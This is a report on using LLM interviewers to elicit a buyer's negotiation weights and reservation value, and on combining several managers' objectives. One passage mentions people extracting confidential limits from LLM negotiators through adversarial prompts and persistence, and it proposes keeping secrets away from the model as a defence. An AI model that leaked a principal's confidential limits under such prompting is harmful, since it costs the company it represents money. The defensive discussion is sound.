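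The agent starts near the bottom of the organisation chart to avoid bothering senior staff. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, scores the description from 0 to 10 and lists what is missing. It then decides whether to ask the same employee another question or move on. If someone mentions a colleague who might know more, the agent moves that colleague to the top of its interview list. A purchasing version could follow referrals from the buyer to the warehouse manager, then to whoever schedules the packing line.

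GPT-4o mini simulated all the employees in the experiment, using descriptions of their jobs, personalities and knowledge. One employee in each company knew everything about the table, and a model of how diseases spread determined which facts reached the others. In 864 simulations, the agent spoke to the fully informed employee only about 30% of the time, so it usually had to piece together the table's description from several employees.

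Zuin and colleagues report "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of the simulations, but this means only that the final description mentioned every column, and the agent had the column names from the start. Their other measures are more informative. An LLM judge gave the column descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence. The agent rated its own final descriptions 7.43 out of 10 on average, but 6.75 when it could compare them with the correct ones. An LLM interviewer that decides for itself when it has learned enough may therefore stop too early.

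The simulated employees also had no careers to protect. Zuin and colleagues were introducing the agent at their employer, Kunumi. They reported better documentation in early results with real employees but gave no figures.

### The Stanford experiment

In a Stanford University experiment, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Working in pairs, the participants negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. One person played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They could make binding offers that included a price and any other terms.

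In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the other group, after the two sides had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each one privately for three minutes. It could read the agreement and the chat, but not the confidential instructions for each role. Participants could paste in as much of those instructions as they liked. The interviewer first asked participants to describe their situation and goals, then suggested terms that might interest them. A second LLM agent read both interviews and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it.

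The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this kind of second agreement in 1985. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can reveal the deadline and may learn that the seller also wants to finish quickly.

Both sides accepted the proposed new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair both refused. The price stayed the same in 73 proposals and fell in the other two. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained any terms besides the price, but all 75 proposals did. Seventy of the proposals specified when or how to pay, 65 dealt with the transfer of the domain and its fees, and 33 included assurances about the domain or related assets.

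Participants who had the interview were also more satisfied with the final agreement, rating their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They gave higher ratings for fairness and the negotiation process too, but not for how clear the agreement was.

Yang and Nyarko conclude that the model routinely found agreements that made at least one side better off and neither side worse off. The acceptance rate doesn't establish this, because they didn't score what each agreement was worth to each side. In the carton example, we can calculate that extending the payment period from 30 to 60 days adds 0.075 to the buyer's utility. In their study, we can't tell whether a new closing date was valuable to the buyer, irrelevant, or slightly inconvenient but not worth refusing. Because the price was already safe, people had little reason to reject reasonable terms.

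The model might also have written many of these terms without interviewing anyone, since most domain sales require the buyer and seller to agree on when to pay and how to transfer the domain. To find out whether the interviews helped, researchers could compare the proposals with ones from a model that had seen only the original agreement. If people accepted both equally often, the interviews would have added little.

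The control group had no interview, so the difference in satisfaction doesn't measure the value of the new terms alone. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the extra attention, from participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted, or from the promise of a "win-win" offer. The interviewed group had been told in advance that an AI would look for win-win improvements. Yang and Nyarko suggest that future experiments score the payoffs and give the control group a comparable activity after the negotiation.

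The participants weren't managers, and they had a page of instructions describing what their character wanted. They could paste in the relevant lines in three minutes. Purchasing managers have no such page, and a company that had one would have little need to interview them.

Before LLMs, researchers tried second agreements with software that had people enter their preferences as numbers before negotiating. Few pairs improved their deals. In a 1997 study cited by Yang and Nyarko, participants said their preferences had shifted during the negotiation, which made the software's suggestions unattractive. The carton manager's answers could also go out of date between the interview and the deal, so the agent should check the important ones again before it commits the company.

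### Suggested answers

The Stanford interviewer often suggested terms, which makes it harder to tell what the participants wanted before the interview. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more often than any other subject. Of the 105 participants whose view was recorded, only 29 clearly wanted it. Professional opportunities and relationships had even less support, with 13 of 57 in favour. The model probably raised both subjects much more often than the participants did.

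These refusals are mildly reassuring, because they show that people don't simply agree to whatever a model proposes. But it is easy to refuse a suggestion you know you don't want, and a manager with no firm view may adopt the suggestion as the answer. One of Korn and colleagues' interviewees was asked how a customer would make a booking, admitted to not being sure, and asked the interviewer for help. The interviewer then wrote out the steps. Similarly, if the carton manager doesn't know what a day of delivery is worth and the interviewer suggests that a cent is typical, the model's guess may be recorded as the manager's view.

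Banning suggestions would have a drawback. In Korn and colleagues' study, 15% of questions introduced new ideas under the short prompt, compared with 10% under the long prompt. The short prompt also uncovered more of the requirements, although it isn't clear from the study whether the new ideas were the reason. The new ideas did sometimes change the direction of the conversation.

A sensible compromise is to ask open questions first and make suggestions only after the manager has run out of things to say. The interviewer should word suggestions neutrally. "Which of these two bids would you have chosen?" is better than "You'd pay a little more for faster delivery, wouldn't you?", which invites agreement. If the manager accepts a suggestion, the interviewer should ask what they would give up for it. For example, if the manager wouldn't pay even a tenth of a cent more per carton for a longer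 contract, contract length doesn't need a weight.

### Reasons to hold back or exaggerate

Managers may know the right answer and have a reason not to give it. Suppose the company judges the carton manager on savings below a stated limit. The manager could give a reservation price of €1.17, instead of the true €1.14, for payment after 60 days and delivery in 10, so that almost any deal looks like a success. The agent might then accept €1.16, a deal worth 0.32, even though the existing offer is worth 0.38.

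A manager who wants the agent to bargain hard might make the opposite mistake and give €1.10 as the limit. The agent would reject a deal at €1.12, which is worth 0.44. A production manager who is afraid of running out of cartons might insist on delivery within five days, although the company has often managed with ten.

The studies here offer no direct evidence on how often purchasing managers hold back information, but they do show that people are less willing to share what they know when they worry about how an AI system will use it. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers one of two videos about what AI can do at work, only one of which explained that employers can train such systems on data about their employees. Workers who saw that version were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or avoid documenting their work. Those with useful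 information in private messages or their AI chat history were also about 6% less willing to share it with their employer. These are stated intentions, and the effect is small, but the workers had only watched a short video. A manager who expects the agent to take over part of their job has a stronger reason to hold back.

Song and colleagues asked participants, after the simulated task, to choose whether to let others in an organisation reuse what they had produced and what the model had extracted from it. Of the participants told that the users would be human professionals, 30 of 31 agreed, compared with 23 of 30 of those told that the users would be AI systems. Those asked about AI systems worried more about losing influence and control. The sales task was close to the subject of this report because the customer wanted a bigger discount than the participant was authorised to give.

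People might be more willing to share what they know if they get credit for it. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a trial at a large consulting firm that has invited about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half can earn recognition and better promotion prospects for the agents they create. The trial runs until July 2027 and has no results yet. Its main outcome is whether employees sign up, so it may not show whether they tell their agents the truth. Credit could even encourage employees to exaggerate if it depends on how impressive the agent looks.

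The best protection against inaccurate answers from the carton buyer is to compare them with the records. The buyer's stated limit of €1.17 conflicts with an email refusing €1.16 on the same terms, and the stated five-day deadline conflicts with the May award for delivery in seven days. The interviewer should ask about such conflicts before correcting anything, because the manager's alternatives may have changed or the earlier decision may have been a mistake. Asking for the target and the walk-away point separately also helps, as does keeping the interview out of the manager's performance review.

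### Keeping the limits private

The interviewer in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* had instructions to avoid collecting confidential information. An interviewer asking about negotiation objectives can't follow that rule, because it needs to collect the reservation price, which suppliers must not find out.

If the carton supplier would sell at €1.06 but learns from a leak that the buyer can pay up to €1.14, it has little reason to offer anything below €1.14. People evidently do keep quiet when information could cost them money. In a procurement experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite, suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred, and revealing this before an auction could lower the price. Only 42% of bidders recommended the location before the auction, but 94% of winning suppliers did so afterwards.

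An LLM that writes to suppliers could leak confidential information. Yang and Nyarko also cite research in which people exploited LLM negotiators through adversarial prompts and persistence, so telling the model to keep the limit secret may not be enough. It is safer to keep the interview record away from the model that writes the messages. A separate rule-based program, like Pactum's, can calculate each offer from the utility function and give the model only the offer. A supplier could still infer something from the pattern of offers, but it couldn't get the model to reveal a limit that the model had never received.

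Yang and Nyarko's own system had a harder job, because one agent read both sides' interviews and wrote a proposal that both sides would see. A proposal to close within two days suggests that at least one side is in a hurry. Revealing that did little harm after the price was settled, but in the middle of a negotiation it could cost the hurried side money. The published results don't include a check on how much participants could infer about each other from the proposals.

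Managers may also want to keep some answers from their colleagues. A buyer might admit to the interviewer that a supplier won because the buyer had no time to compare bids, but not if the head of purchasing will read the transcript. Yang and Nyarko cite mixed evidence on whether people are more open with machines. In one study, people disclosed more when they thought they were talking to a computer, while another found no difference. The interviewer should say at the start who will see the answers. The company could restrict access to the transcript and give the head of purchasing the agreed objectives to approve, although someone would still need to be able to trace each number back to the manager's words.

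## Turning statements into weights and a reservation value

By this stage the model has read the carton company's files and interviewed its purchasing manager. It has a ranking from the policy, limits from past awards and a page of the manager's remarks, but the agent needs three weights and a reservation value. Decision analysts worked out most of the arithmetic for this step long before LLMs existed. The evidence on how an LLM can help comes from tests on related tasks, such as choosing flats or bidding for electronics. None of these tests involved a purchasing manager, and most used software to simulate the people.

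### Ranges and swing weighting

Suppose the manager says that price is twice as important as delivery. If this means the price weight is twice the delivery weight, and the ranges are 20 cents and ten days, then a day is worth one cent. But the manager may have been thinking of this month's quotes, which differ by only ten cents. In that case, a day is worth half a cent. If the manager was instead thinking of the 20-cent range and deliveries between 7 and 12 days, a day is worth two cents. The manager's statement is consistent with all three values. Parnell and Trainor (2009) state in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that importance weights of this kind have no mathematical definition.

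A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of choosing a family car. Safety matters a great deal to most buyers, but it should have little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. Similarly, if every carton supplier delivers in nine or ten days, delivery time should have a small weight, even if the manager is very worried about running out of cartons.

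In swing weighting, the interviewer avoids the problem by asking about the ranges directly. The interviewer describes the worst deal in the ranges, which is €1.20 with 30 days to pay and delivery in 15 days, and asks which single issue the manager would most like to move to its best value. The manager picks price, so the swing from €1.20 to €1.00 gets 100 points. The interviewer then asks how much the swing in delivery from 15 days to 5 is worth by comparison, and the manager says 40. The swing from 30 to 90 days of credit gets 25. Dividing each number by the total of 165 gives weights of 0.61 for price, 0.24 for delivery and 0.15 for payment, which are very close to the true weights.

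The method is still in use. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) obtained weights this way in individual interviews with 11 stakeholders. But Parnell and Trainor found that students who said they understood swing weights went back to judging importance as soon as a question felt familiar. A manager will probably do the same, so an LLM interviewer should be instructed never to record a comparison without both ends of both ranges.

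Parnell and Trainor's own remedy is a grid in which analysts place each issue in a column for its importance and a row for how widely it varies. An issue that ranks high on both must have a larger weight than any other, but the grid doesn't determine whether an important issue with a narrow range outweighs a less important one with a wide range. When the US Army used the method to compare about 100 bases, three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the grid.

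### Statements as inequalities

A manager who can't decide whether delivery deserves 40 points or 35 may still be sure, for example, that the full price swing matters at least twice as much as the full delivery swing. Each statement like this is an inequality that rules out some combinations of weights.

| Statement | Inequality | Price weight | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 20 cents matters at least twice as much as gaining ten days of delivery | price ≥ 2 × delivery | 0 to 1 | 33% |
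| Gaining ten days of delivery matters at least as much as sixty days of credit | delivery ≥ payment | 0.5 to 1 | 8% |
| A day of delivery is worth at least half a cent | delivery ≥ 0.25 × price | 0.5 to 0.8 | 5% |

Each row also includes the statements above it. After the first two, the price weight is lowest when price is exactly twice delivery and delivery equals payment, which gives 0.50 for price and 0.25 each for delivery and payment. The price weight can be as high as 1 because the first two statements allow delivery and payment to have zero weight. A day is worth 2 × (delivery weight ÷ price weight) cents, so the third statement, that a day is worth at least half a cent, means that the delivery weight is at least a quarter of the price weight. The highest possible price weight is then 0.80, with delivery at 0.20 and payment at 0.

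The possible combinations of three weights can be drawn as a triangle, and the last column shows how much of its area is left. Three fairly modest statements rule out 95% of it.

The agent may not need exact weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use a rule from decision analysis under which an option is chosen only if every remaining combination of weights favours it. Suppose the buyer again has to choose between one bid of €1.08 with 30 days to pay and delivery in 12 days, and another of €1.10 with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10. With weights of 0.80 for price and 0.20 for delivery, the first bid wins because it is two cents cheaper, while delivery two days sooner is worth only one cent and the longer time to pay is worth nothing. With the true weights, the second bid wins. Both sets of weights satisfy all three statements, so the agent should ask another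 question before it chooses.

### Choosing the next question

The best question is about whatever the remaining combinations of weights differ on most. The two furthest apart are 0.50 for price with 0.25 each for delivery and payment, and 0.80 for price with 0.20 for delivery and nothing for payment. Thirty more days of credit are worth five cents a carton under the first combination and nothing under the second, so the next question should be about credit.

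The prices in the question matter too. If the interviewer asked whether the manager would pay six cents more for thirty extra days, the manager would have to say no, because the extra days can be worth at most five cents. At 1.5 cents, almost exactly half of the remaining combinations imply a yes. So the interviewer asks, "Would you rather pay €1.115 after 60 days or €1.10 after 30, with delivery in ten days either way?" The true value of the extra credit is 2.5 cents, so the manager chooses the longer term. That answer leaves 2.5% of the original triangle, with a price weight between 0.5 and 0.71.

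It also settles the choice between the two bids, because the second is now better under every remaining combination. The extra credit is worth at least 1.5 cents and the two days at least one cent, which together exceed the two-cent price difference.

Market researchers automated this kind of questioning in the early 2000s with the polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues. As Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, a program finds the centre and longest axis of the region of possible weights. For the weights at each end of that axis, it designs the product that scores highest without exceeding a set score under the central weights. The person then chooses between the two products, which rules out some of the possible weights.

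*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) lists the method's criteria for a good question. Neither option should be better on everything, the two answers should be about equally likely, and the regions they leave should be similar in shape. With the older method, successive questions can turn out nearly alike. Wei and colleagues instead choose groups of questions that cut the region at right angles to one another, and they prove that the region then shrinks at a steady rate. In their simulations, the new method was about as fast as the old one on weighted sums like the carton buyer's, so its main advantage there is the proven rate.

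Both methods assume that the person never answers wrongly. If the carton manager misread the question and chose €1.10 after 30 days, the program would discard the true weights, and no later answer could bring them back. Other methods allow for mistakes. Bertsimas and O'Hair's method lets a limited number of past answers be wrong. Bayesian methods give every combination of weights a probability, so an answer that conflicts with a combination makes it less likely without ruling it out.

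Pan and colleagues tried reference questions on real preferences outside purchasing, using the recorded judgements of 80 people who had compared chatbot answers on several criteria. With at most four comparisons per person, some set of weights fitted everything the person had said for 78 of the 80. But when the elicited weights settled a previously undecided comparison, they disagreed with the person's overall choice 15% of the time, compared with 0.7% when one answer was at least as good on every criterion. Weights that fit everything a manager has said can therefore still predict the next choice badly.

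The agent eventually needs one set of weights to calculate its offers. *PREF-XAI* (2026) warns that an arbitrary pick from the compatible sets may not represent the user, and one of its solutions is to average many sampled sets. For the carton buyer, the average after four statements is 0.61 for price, 0.23 for delivery and 0.16 for payment. This is close to the true weights partly by luck. The average after three statements was 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, which puts the weight for payment more than a third too low.

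### Three roles for the language model

The simplest design is to let the LLM choose the weights. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) describes an algorithm in which an LLM reads a user's description of what they want and assigns a weight to each numerical attribute. The program scores the available items with those weights and picks the best, and the LLM then revises the weights over several rounds. This takes almost none of the user's time, but the quality of the weights depends on how well the LLM guesses the user's priorities.

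Those guesses can depend on how the question is asked. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models short descriptions of what a traveller or tenant wanted. They asked for the most, in dollars, that the person would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room, and for the price change that would make one offer as good as another. The gap between the maximum prices for two offers should match that price change. The researchers asked every question 15 times to average out random variation, but the two methods still disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the methods clearly favoured different offers. Even the best-fitting set of values typically missed the models' answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

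The test included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so weak models don't fully explain the inconsistency. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, though people are also inconsistent, and they can't say which of a model's answers was closer to what a person would want. Still, a company that asks an LLM what a day of delivery is worth should ask in at least two ways. If one answer is half a cent and the other is two cents, the company needs to ask the manager.

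An LLM can also settle a trade-off without mentioning a weight. In another of Pan and colleagues' tests, six smaller models compared pairs of answers already scored on five criteria. They were told to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of such cases. When they chose the same answer in both orders of presentation, it was always the one that was better on more criteria, although they had been told not to count. In a carton tender, a model that did this would favour a bid with faster delivery and longer credit at almost any price. Models with reasoning switched on nearly always followed the rule when they had the scores. But when GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, and its instructions didn't say how to resolve trade-offs, it chose a winner without stating its assumption in 30% of the conflicts.

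In the second design, the LLM only translates the manager's statements into constraints. It turns "I'd pay at least half a cent a day" into "delivery ≥ 0.25 × price", and an ordinary program works out which weights satisfy all the constraints. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) supports this design, as it found LLMs unreliable at solving optimisation problems by themselves but effective at translating constraints and preferences into code for a solver. A person can also check each translation against the manager's words, which is impossible with a weight the LLM made up. The drawback is that the program can use only what the manager has said, so the manager may have to answer a lot of questions.

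The third design starts with the LLM's guess and corrects it using the person's choices, much as the statistical method in the section on deal records did with past choices. Two studies tested versions of this design.

### The auction proxies and the housing study

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, simulated auctions in which three bidders compete for six items, such as headphones and tablets. Bidders can bid on any combination of items, and some items are worth more together or can replace each other. Stating a value for each of the 64 possible combinations would be tedious, so each bidder has a proxy that asks it questions and bids on its behalf. A classical proxy asks what a combination is worth, or whether the bidder is happy with it at a given price, and gradually learns the exact values.

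The best LLM proxy began with one open question about the bidder's preferences, then estimated the value of every bundle it hadn't asked about. Huang and colleagues cut these estimates by a quarter to avoid overbidding. They measured efficiency, the total value the bidders got from their items as a share of the maximum possible. Auctions using this proxy reached 75% efficiency after two exchanges with each bidder, compared with ten for the classical proxy.

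In the same comparison, an LLM proxy that chose its own questions but didn't estimate any values was no faster than the classical proxy. Adding the estimates cut the number of exchanges from ten to four, and adding the open question cut it to two. For the carton buyer, this suggests letting the manager talk freely first and having the LLM fill in provisional values straight away.

However, GPT-4o mini wrote the bidders' preferences and played both the proxies and all 27 bidders, so it may have been good at guessing values that it would have invented itself. Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned similar values to the same descriptions, which is mildly reassuring, but people may describe their wishes less clearly than the simulated bidders did.

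For longer auctions, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that relies on the LLM for the first ten rounds and then switches to the classical method, while the LLM's estimates shrink by 5% a round. The hybrid approximated the bidder's values better than the classical proxy throughout the first 50 exchanges. The classical proxy reached the exact values about ten exchanges sooner, because the LLM had asked some poor questions. A company can rarely ask a manager 50 questions about cartons, so the early advantage matters more.

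The housing study tested starting estimates more directly. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) had an LLM interview simulated home-seekers about what they wanted. The LLM returned limits, such as a maximum price or travel time, and either weights for the features or just a ranking of them. If it returned a ranking, a program drew the weights at random, with higher-ranked features more likely to get larger weights. The system used these weights to answer five practice comparisons, then asked the home-seeker to choose one home from each of 25 pairs and updated its estimate after each choice.

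The test used property listings from Madrid and measured how often the system put two homes in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5. The system scored 0.488 when it started from weights that the LLM had named and 0.613 when it started from the ranking. The home-seeker's 25 choices never made up for the wrong starting weights, presumably because the system had been too confident in them.

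The better score is less impressive beside the 0.605 scored by a fixed set of weights that the researchers wrote by hand, without any interview. Each figure had a margin of error of 0.024. Eichelbeck and colleagues point out that the fixed weights probably suited most of their four types of home-seeker, all of whom would prefer to pay less. The formula centred the random draws on zero, so the ranking determined only how large a weight was likely to be, and some weights could have the wrong sign. Inconsistent answers from the LLM that played the home-seekers may have lowered all the scores.

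For cartons, combining the second and third designs seems best. The LLM translates what the manager has said into inequalities. Where it has to guess, it guesses a ranking or a wide range, which the manager can correct by making a few choices. Neither study supports giving an agent weights that the LLM states directly.

### When sources disagree

The value of a day of delivery has come up in several places, and the program should keep each figure separately.

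| Source | Value of a day | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, paragraph 5 | Less than 2 cents | Prices of €1.00 to €1.20, delivery in 5 to 15 days |
| Two past awards | 0.6 to 1 cent | Assumes the table of bids left nothing out |
| Manager's interview | 0.8 to 1 cent | At least a week of cartons in stock |

These figures agree, and the range consistent with all three is 0.8 to 1 cent. They aren't all independent, though, because the interviewer's question was about one of the two awards.

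Suppose a statistical model of all the company's awards returns 1.23 cents. No set of weights fits both this figure and the interview. It is better to check first whether the two sources describe the same thing than to average them, which would give about 1.07 cents, a value neither supports. In an earlier example, the 1.23 cents came from fast suppliers whose cartons also never jammed the packing machine, so it included the value of reliability. Other apparent conflicts disappear once both sources cover the same dates or ranges. If a conflict remains, the interviewer can show the manager both figures and ask about the difference.

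Some conflicts don't need settling before a deal. Parnell and Trainor record disagreements about weights and then test whether they affect the choice, which they often don't. The second of the two carton bids wins whether delivery a day sooner is worth 1.23 cents or 0.9. But if a supplier asked five cents more for delivery five days sooner, the buyer should accept at the higher value and refuse at the lower. In an example from the British guide, quite small changes to three of the four weights, such as raising one from 50% to 60%, move the second-ranked option into first place.

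Each weight should also be stored with its range, because it can be badly wrong for a different one. If the buyer's next tender allows delivery only between 5 and 10 days and someone reuses the old weights, the delivery weight of 0.25 covers five days instead of ten. The agent then values a day at 1.67 cents, twice its true worth. A program that stores the trade-off rate of 0.83 cents per day can calculate the right weight for any range.

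Recording the source of each inequality also makes updates easier. If the company replaces its policy, the program can remove only the inequality based on it and recalculate. An LLM's guess should have its own label so that nobody later mistakes it for something the manager said.

### A reservation value from a real alternative

The reservation value is easier to find than the weights, provided someone identifies what the buyer would do without a deal. Here, the buyer would take the other supplier's offer of €1.14 with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10 days. That offer's weighted score, 0.38, is the reservation value.

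A common mistake is to use the manager's target as the reservation value. Suppose the manager hopes to pay €1.08 on the same terms, a deal worth 0.56. An agent with a reservation value of 0.56 would reject €1.10, which is worth 0.50. The buyer would then fall back on the offer at €1.14 and pay four cents more per carton. The target can guide the agent's opening offers, but not its decision to walk away.

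The alternative may also be uncertain. The other supplier might withdraw, for example, forcing the buyer to buy at short notice for €1.18, with 30 days to pay and delivery in 12 days. That purchase is worth 0.135, so if the chance of withdrawal is 20%, the reservation value falls to 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.33. For an offer with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10 days, the reservation price rises to nearly €1.16. The program should store the alternative offer and its expiry date along with the 0.38, because that value changes whenever the weights or the alternatives change.

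### The cost of wrong weights

Suppose the manager says in the interview that late cartons are the worst thing that can happen, and the LLM turns this into weights of 0.35 for price, 0.15 for payment and 0.50 for delivery. A supplier offers a price of €1.18, with 30 days to pay and delivery in 5 days.

| | Extracted weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's offer: €1.18, 30 days, 5 days | 0.535 | 0.31 |
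| Alternative: €1.14, 60 days, 10 days | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The agent compares 0.535 with 0.43 and accepts the deal. This is correct by its own figures, by which a day is worth 2.9 cents and the deal is six cents a carton better than the alternative. In fact, the buyer pays four cents more per carton, gives up credit worth 2.5 cents, and gains five days worth about 4.2 cents. The net loss is 2.3 cents a carton, or about €23,000 on an order of a million cartons.

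The manager's first statement would have prevented this, because it requires the price weight to be at least twice the delivery weight. Correcting the reservation value wouldn't have helped, since the agent would still have scored the offer at 0.535. The agent didn't need exact weights to reject the offer. Under any weights consistent with the four statements above, the five days gained are worth at most five cents, while the offer costs four cents more and loses credit worth at least 1.5 cents, so it is worse than the alternative.

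### Agents that neglect their weights

Correct weights are useful only if the agent uses them when it bargains. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents buy and sell cars in simulated negotiations over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. Each agent had a utility function with random weights. Its prompt listed the terms as critical, important or flexible, without the numerical weights, and included an instruction to give up flexible terms in exchange for critical ones.

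In 123 deals for a saloon car, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side's utility depended on price. The sellers also tended to concede other terms without getting a higher price in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way instead.

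Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. The deals were no more efficient, and when both agents knew the other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, and newer models may bargain better. The set-up also gave the agents little reason to hold out for better terms. Each agent's reservation value was the utility of the worst contract it could sign, and its prompt said that any deal above that value was better than no deal. For the carton buyer, this would mean accepting anything better than €1.20 with 30 days to pay and delivery in 15 days. If the agents had had a real alternative to a deal, the final prices might have been further from the opening ones.

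It would be safer to let ordinary software do the scoring, as Pactum's does, and use the LLM only to write the messages. The software could block any deal worth less than 0.38, which would have stopped the offer of €1.18 if the weights were right. But if the supplier opened at €1.15 and would have accepted €1.06, a drift towards the opening price could still leave the buyer paying €1.13, and the software would allow the deal.

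## Combining the objectives of several managers

The interview answers so far came from one purchasing manager. A carton order also matters to the finance manager, who has to pay for it, and to the production manager, who needs the cartons on time. Managers can disagree even when each is right about their own department, whereas when two documents conflict, one of them is often out of date. The studies below cover the theory of group decisions and experiments on how professional buyers choose. None of them used an LLM to combine managers' objectives.

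### An average and a vote

Suppose the LLM interviews all three managers and works out their weights over the usual ranges. The purchasing manager's weights are the buyer's true weights. The company then has to choose between a fast offer at €1.15 with delivery in 7 days and a slow one at €1.10 with delivery in 12 days. Both allow 60 days to pay.

| | Price weight | Payment weight | Delivery weight | Fast offer | Slow offer |
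|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| Finance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.480 |
| Production | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.565 | 0.390 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.465 | 0.440 |

The fast offer wins with the average weights, but the slow offer wins a vote by two to one. The production manager's strong preference outweighs two milder ones in the average but counts as only one vote. Here the vote agrees with the true weights because the purchasing manager happens to be in the middle.

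A deeper problem is that the average depends on how each manager's utility is scaled. Each runs from 0 to 1 by convention, which doesn't mean that going from the worst deal to the best matters equally to all three managers. Suppose someone extends the delivery range to 45 days to cover the seasonal cartons that the policy exempts from its 15-day limit. The production manager's scale would then have to cover thirty more days of delay, so the fast offer's lead on it would shrink from 0.175 to 0.066. The slow offer's leads would shrink much less, from 0.075 to 0.058 for finance and from 0.025 to 0.014 for purchasing. The average would now favour the slow offer, even though every manager would still make the same choices as before and neither offer has changed.

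Adding managers' utilities properly requires knowing how much a gain for one manager is worth compared with a gain for another. We can't learn this from their choices alone, because each manager's choices are equally consistent with any scale for that manager's utility. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, point out that marketing researchers have nevertheless modelled the preferences of families and committees as averages, sometimes giving parents more weight than children. They object that it is unclear which real decision process, if any, an average describes.

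Voting avoids the problem of scales, but the majority's preferences can form a cycle. For example, a third offer might be €1.16 with 90 days to pay and delivery in 10 days. Finance and production prefer it to the slow offer. Purchasing and production prefer the fast offer to it. Purchasing and finance, as before, prefer the slow offer to the fast one. No utility function can represent this cycle, and the winner depends on which two offers the managers compare first.

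Other voting rules don't remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet four reasonable-sounding conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of individual rankings, ranks one option above another if everyone does, ranks any two options using only how people rank those two, and doesn't let one person dictate the result. Csaszar and Eklund reply that although Arrow's theorem rules out an ideal procedure, a company already has an actual one that we can describe.

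### Decision rights

That procedure consists largely of decision rights, which determine who may approve, veto or set limits on a deal. A survey of the three managers would weight the finance and production managers' opinions on delivery equally, even though the company may have given the two quite different powers.

Suppose production can set the latest delivery date, finance can set the shortest payment term, and purchasing chooses among the remaining offers. If production sets a limit of 12 days, both original offers qualify and purchasing picks the slow one. If the limit is 10 days, only the fast one qualifies. Production's weight of 0.55 for delivery doesn't affect either result. The agent needs production's limit as a constraint and purchasing's weights to choose among the offers that meet it.

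Letting a manager set limits can be expensive when someone else pays for them. With the true weights, the slow offer is worth about 0.8 cents more per carton than the fast one, so an unnecessary 10-day limit would cost the company over €8,000 on a million cartons. The LLM could show the production manager this figure and ask whether the limit is worth the cost.

Some decision rights are in the documents. The carton policy requires the head of purchasing to sign for orders above €25,000, and approval emails show who else the buyers consult. But a written rule may be less binding than it appears. *Price, Quality, and Incumbency in Procurement Auctions* (Tunca, Wu and Zhong, 2014) describes how General Electric announces a scoring rule for bids but reserves the right to choose a supplier it finds more suitable. An LLM that read only the rule would extract the correct weights but would not identify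 who can overrule them.

Much less is known about how departments share these decisions. *Cross‐Functional Influence and the Supplier Selection Decision in Competitive Environments* notes a lack of research on how purchasing and engineering staff choose suppliers together. Departments may not always disagree. Rotterdam School of Management reports no significant difference between the purchase preferences of purchasing and maintenance managers. It therefore makes sense to check whether the managers' weights lead to different choices before working out how to combine the weights.

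The managers may also disagree partly because they know different facts. The finance manager knows what it costs the company to borrow, and the production manager knows how often the packing line has nearly run out of cartons. If the LLM passes each manager's facts to the others before asking for weights, their weights should differ less.

### From utilities to probabilities of approval

Csaszar and Eklund's method derives a utility function for the whole organisation from its members' utilities and its approval procedure. It first converts each member's utility into a probability of approving a deal. It then combines the probabilities according to the procedure, and finally asks what utility a single person would need to have in order to approve with the same probability. The formula is

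U = F⁻¹( G( F(u₁), F(u₂), …, F(u_N) ) )

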